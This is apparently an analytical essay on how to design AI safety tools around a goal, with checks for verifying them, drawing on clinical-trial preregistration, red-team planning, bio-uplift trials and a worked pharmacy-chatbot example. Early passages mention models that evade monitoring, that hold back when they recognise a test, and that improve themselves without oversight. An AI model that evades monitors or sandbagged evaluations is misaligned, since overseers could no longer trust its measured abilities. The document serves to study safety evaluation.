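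Like earlier critics, Kaplan thinks the measure is easy to game. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, he argues that a developer could evade the limit at almost no cost. A limit on pretraining would also push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

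Pachocki had anticipated part of this. Larsen and colleagues note that he listed four problems himself: losses are hard to compare between companies, they are not tied to tests that anyone can act on, they miss progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. The first problem is serious because OpenAI measured its models on its own private code. Pachocki also proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so Kaplan's figures refute only the case for a limit on perplexity alone, which Pachocki had not made. Larsen and colleagues think even a simple perplexity limit would help somewhat, though less than other ways of slowing development.

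Kaplan would keep tracking loss but add a score for ability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. The last reflects a slightly different goal, since he mainly wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. These measures can also fail, because a model that recognises a test might hold back, and a company could make little effort to bring out the model's best performance. But even with loopholes, a test of whether a model can evade monitoring is much more relevant to control than a prediction score is.

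OpenAI's proposal still lacks a success criterion. Altman and Brockman say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the threshold should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that did not. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh for a proposal a day old, but the proposal rules nothing out until somebody names a first limit.

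The companies could settle the monitoring requirement before they agree on a metric. For example, they might promise not to train a stronger model until independent testers had planted 300 sabotage attempts in realistic work and the monitors had caught all but three. Perplexity could then help them decide when to repeat the test.

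## How to check that a safety tool was designed from its goal

An outsider could check a promise that monitors will catch all but three of 300 sabotage attempts, because the promise includes a test, a pass mark and a decision. The five checks below would let outsiders check other safety tools in the same way. They build on the four-part test and also cover what an organisation does after it adopts a tool.

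| Check | Evidence needed | What counts as failure | How an organisation could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated public record | The aim and success criterion, posted before any results where the organisation cannot alter the date | No record, a late one, or an unexplained change | Run the test privately first and register only what passes |
| Evaluability assessment | Planning documents and interviews with staff | Informed readers disagree about what result would count against the tool | State a precise goal that helps nobody |
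| Decision rule | A published rule linking results to actions, and a record of what the organisation then did | No result would have changed the decision, or the organisation ignored the rule | Set a threshold that the system already meets |
| Comparison | Results with and without the tool, under similar conditions | Nobody compared, or the study was too small to detect a difference that matters | Compare the tool with an unusually weak alternative |
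| Review date | A date, a responsible person and a published decision | The date passes without a decision | Renew automatically, or use the review to drop an inconvenient safeguard |

A tool can pass all five checks and still not work, but then people will be able to find out.

### A dated public record

Medicine has long experience with such records. In 2000, two public registries opened where researchers could post their plan for a clinical trial before the trial began. In 2005, a committee of medical journal editors made this preregistration a condition for considering a trial for publication. The plan names a primary outcome, the main result by which the researchers will judge the treatment.

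The plan has to define that outcome exactly. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that researchers reanalysed using eight definitions of bleeding. Depending on the definition, the odds ratio ranged from 0.23, a large difference between the treatments, to 0.94, almost none. Anyone who chose the definition after seeing the data could have reported either result. A red team could likewise choose its result by deciding after the test which failures were "serious".

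Registration has not stopped researchers from switching outcomes. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled earlier surveys and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies differed from their plan on at least one primary outcome, and 50% to 75% on a secondary one. Those figures include changes that the researchers declared, which are usually of little concern. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues counted declared changes as correct and still found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials that five leading journals published over six weeks. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found that trials with a changed primary outcome tend to report larger effects.

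Errors were hard to correct even when someone pointed them out. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received. In another experiment, giving peer reviewers the registered plans did not reduce the discrepancies. Somebody therefore needs the job of comparing the plan with the report, and the power to publish what they find. But without the registries, nobody could have counted the changes.

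An outsider should also check when the organisation posted its plan. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found that researchers had registered 49 of 101 trials retrospectively. In the 23 trials with a switched primary outcome, the researchers never mentioned the change.

### AI evaluations that fixed their criteria first

In 2026, several AI researchers set their criteria before running their studies, and some published results that failed those criteria. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of how language models turn written theories into software, applied 27 criteria in each of four conditions. Only 19 of the 108 checks passed, and the study reported its hypotheses as unsupported. Without the registered list of criteria, the paper could have focused on the 19 checks that passed.

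*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), on how language models describe themselves, fixed 13 predictions in advance, along with the wording to use if any failed. Nine predictions were correct. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested whether clearer instructions improve AI judges. The judges agreed more often with one another but no more often with people, which matters to anyone who uses such judges to score red-team attacks.

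Where researchers keep the record affects how far outsiders can trust it. *Agreement Without Alignment* acknowledges that its plan was self-registered, not filed with an outside registry. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its pass marks in a file with a tracked history, because criteria written in ordinary language are easy to reword after an inconvenient result. It argues that any tampering would be visible in that history, but the file's owner can rewrite the history, so this is true only if somebody else has a copy. An outside registry is safer. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) used one to fix four criteria, all of which its model had to meet, and handled a later change of model through an amendment.

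Even an outside registry cannot rule out a private trial run before registration. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) solves this problem by registering a plan to test models that did not yet exist. The paper tried its method on 14 existing models, registered the plan on 25 March 2026, and then applied it to six models released later.

These are research studies, and the researchers did not have to decide whether to release a product. A failed prediction had much less serious consequences for them than a failed safety test would have for a developer.

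### Is the aim clear enough to evaluate?

A dated plan can still be too vague to test. Evaluators of public programmes developed evaluability assessment in the 1970s to deal with this problem, because organisations were evaluating programmes before the programmes were ready. *An Evaluability Assessment of the West Virginia Physical Activity Plan, 2015* describes what different versions of the method have in common. Assessors read the programme's documents, interview staff about its daily operation, and examine the theory of how its activities should produce the result. They then judge whether the programme could plausibly achieve its aims and whether a full evaluation is feasible. *Evaluability assessment of "growing healthy communities"* lists disagreement among the people involved, unrealistic goals and unclear outcomes among the typical problems.

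An assessor could ask a developer's engineers, policy staff and managers separately what a safety tool should change and for whom. If they gave three different answers, the developer would need to settle the aim before paying for an evaluation. The assessor could also ask two outsiders to read the plan and each write down a result that would show the tool had failed. One tester whom Ren and colleagues interviewed worked from an assigned list of keywords and said the team had no broader goal to discuss, so that exercise would probably fail the assessment.

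Staff may prefer a vague aim. *Recommendations and Improvements for the Evaluation of Integrated Community-Wide Interventions Approaches* reports interviews with people who worked on a Dutch programme for children's health. Most of the epidemiologists understood that concrete goals were important but found them difficult to set, because they did not want to be accountable for specific goals they thought unattainable. An AI developer that worries about regulators and lawsuits has an even stronger reason to be vague.

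An organisation can also satisfy a careless assessor with a precise but useless goal, such as 500 hours of red-teaming. Assessors should ask how reaching the goal would help the people named in the plan.

### A rule, a comparison and a review date

A decision rule commits an organisation to a response before it knows the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to report what evidence would have changed their conclusion about a model's chemical and biological abilities, and whether they registered this beforehand. Its sample rule raises a model's risk tier if at least three of five conditions are met, such as the model beating the average expert on two or more benchmarks, or novices doing at least 30 percentage points better with the model's help.

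*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that the spring 2025 reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not state concretely what would have falsified their conclusions. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how it would combine them. The paper accepts that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, because the science is young, but suggests that they publish an indicative set of worrying results, which they could later revise. That is a sensible compromise if they date and explain every revision. Otherwise, they could change the set whenever a model produced one of those results.

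The rule should also cover unclear results. Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because its tests could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents trading with one another, fixed three possible verdicts: a pass, a clean negative, and an inconclusive result whose cause the researchers had to name.

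A threshold announced in advance is much weaker protection when the developer alone judges whether its model has crossed it. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, agreed with the conclusion but found that it depended heavily on subjective judgements, possibly from fewer than ten experts. Anthropic had disclosed no independent check.

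Comparing a model's test results with and without a safety tool shows whether the tool makes a difference. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should publish test results from before and after they add protections. Those results describe the model, but a tool's goal usually concerns people, so better results may not show that the tool met its goal.

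The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with risky biology shows how hard it is to measure effects on people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks resembling those needed to make a virus. All of them had the internet, and about half also had leading AI models. The registered primary outcome was completing three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

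This is reassuring, but so few people finished that the trial could not rule out AI more than doubling the success rate. A developer that treated "no significant difference" as proof of safety could pass its own rule by running a small study. The rule should state the largest acceptable effect and require a study big enough to rule out a larger one.

Hong and colleagues also used models without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much the models might help but didn't measure how much the safeguards would prevent. Measuring that would have required a third group using the same models with the safeguards on. Even two-group trials were rare at the time. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a two-group trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with 8 to 10 people in each group.

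Results about mid-2025 models are weak evidence about models released 18 months later, so any decision based on those results needs a review date. An organisation could promise that on that date a named person will publish the case for keeping, changing or dropping the tool. If nobody makes a case, dropping the tool is a sensible default for paperwork, but the organisation should keep a safeguard against serious harm until there is evidence that it is useless or that something else works better.

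### Questions for a red team

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some instructions contained no statement of what counted as harmful, while others had detailed criteria for many categories. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Feffer and colleagues offer a bank of questions to help planners make such choices deliberately. The main ones are, in brief:

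| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Before | Which version of the model will the team test, and with what safeguards? What is the threat model? Which vulnerability matters, why that one, and how much risk is acceptable? What would count as success? Who is on the team? |
| During | How much time and computing power do testers have, and would a real attacker have the same? What instructions, access and tools do they get? |
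| After | Who will see the report, and why are any details withheld? What did the exercise cost? Did it succeed by the criteria set beforehand? Who will fix the faults, and how will anyone check the fixes? |

A developer could answer most of these questions without having a goal, simply by listing its testers, tools and budget. But it can't answer the questions about acceptable risk and success without saying what the exercise should achieve. A vague answer becomes embarrassing when the developer must later say whether the exercise succeeded. Planners must also say whether they want to illustrate a few weaknesses, find a broad range of them or assess one specific risk, which forces them to choose between designs.

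The bank is missing a question about who should be safer as a result and another about what decision will depend on the findings. Its questions about fixes come only after the exercise, when the developer may already have announced a launch date. Feffer and colleagues worry that red-teaming could become "an approval-stamping process", and they present the bank as a starting point for others to improve.

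### One exercise, planned twice

Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot for an online pharmacy that can look up customers' orders and addresses. A vague plan might read: "Ten testers will spend a week looking for harmful behaviour, and we will address significant findings before launch."

A goal-first plan could begin with a customer who has moved to escape a violent former partner. The goal is that the chatbot does not help him find her. The threat model has the three parts that Chouldechova and colleagues recommend:

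- **Success criterion:** the attacker learns enough to identify the building where she lives.
- **Range of requests:** he may ask directly, pretend to be her, or ask the chatbot to confirm a guess.
- **Conditions:** he knows her name, date of birth and old address, has no technical training, and has two hours.

The developer's red team attacks the chatbot, and engineers fix the faults it finds. An outside firm then recruits 300 people and creates fictional customers whose addresses the developer does not know. Half the recruits attack the fixed version and half attack the unfixed version, without knowing which they have. The firm pays recruits a bonus for each successful attack so that they try hard.

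The developer decides to accept at most a 2% chance that such an attacker succeeds. If none of the 150 people attacking the fixed version succeeds, a true rate above 2% is unlikely, by the same reasoning as for the refund agent (0.98¹⁵⁰ is about 5%). The chatbot may then launch with access to addresses. If anyone succeeds, it launches without that access. This rule is strict enough that a chatbot with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would still fail about 14% of the time, and the developer has to accept that before the test begins.

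| Check | Vague plan | Goal-first plan |
|---|---|---|
| Dated public record | An internal memo that leaves "harmful" undefined | The threat model and rule, in an outside registry before the 300 people start |
| Evaluability | Two readers could disagree about which findings are "significant" | Two readers would name the same failure: somebody identifies the building |
| Decision rule | The launch goes ahead whatever the testers find | One success removes access to addresses |
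| Comparison | None | The chatbot with and without the red team's fixes |
| Review date | None | Six months after launch, or earlier if the model changes; a named manager publishes the decision |

The comparison shows whether the red team helped, and the decision rule determines whether the chatbot can launch with access. If 12 people succeed against the old version and none against the new one, the red team has helped and the chatbot can launch with access. If three succeed against the new one instead, the red team has still helped, but the chatbot fails. If nobody succeeds against either version, the chatbot can launch with access, but the developer has no evidence that its red team's fixes reduced this risk. At the review, the developer might reasonably decide to spend the money on something else.

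### Unforeseen harms

A plan this narrow could miss other dangerous disclosures. For example, the chatbot might never reveal an address but tell anyone which branch a customer collects her medicine from. The former partner could then wait for her there, but none of the 300 recruits would earn a bonus for discovering this flaw. The case studies by Feffer and colleagues suggest that an open-ended search would be more likely to find it.

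The developer can search openly and still test strictly by separating exploration from confirmation. During exploration, testers try whatever they like, with no pass mark. If they discover the problem with the branches, the developer adds it to the registered plan, and new testers measure how often an attacker can exploit it. Hong and colleagues separated the two kinds of evidence in a similar way. When they pooled all the laboratory tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They labelled this analysis post hoc and did not replace the registered result with it.

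A serious discovery during exploration should be enough to stop a launch, but approval should require more than finding nothing. The plan should also set a minimum time for exploration, because a developer in a hurry will be tempted to cut the stage that has no pass mark.

### Goals written to fit a tool

A developer that already employs a red team may write a goal that red-teaming can meet. Dated records are only a partial defence, because they can show that the developer announced the tool months before it stated the goal, or changed the goal after results came in, but not why it chose that goal. Prieto and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where registering a trial makes later changes easier to spot but cannot remove a bias already in its design.

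It would also help if the record listed the alternatives the developer considered. At the pharmacy, the obvious alternative is never to give the chatbot addresses. If customers seldom need to discuss addresses in a chat, this would protect the woman better than any amount of testing, with little downside. A plan that does not mention this option probably started from the decision to use a red team instead of from the goal. Starting early, as Majumdar and colleagues advise, would keep such alternatives available.

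Other people can help set the goal. Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. The staff of a domestic violence shelter, for example, might tell the pharmacy that 2% is far too high.
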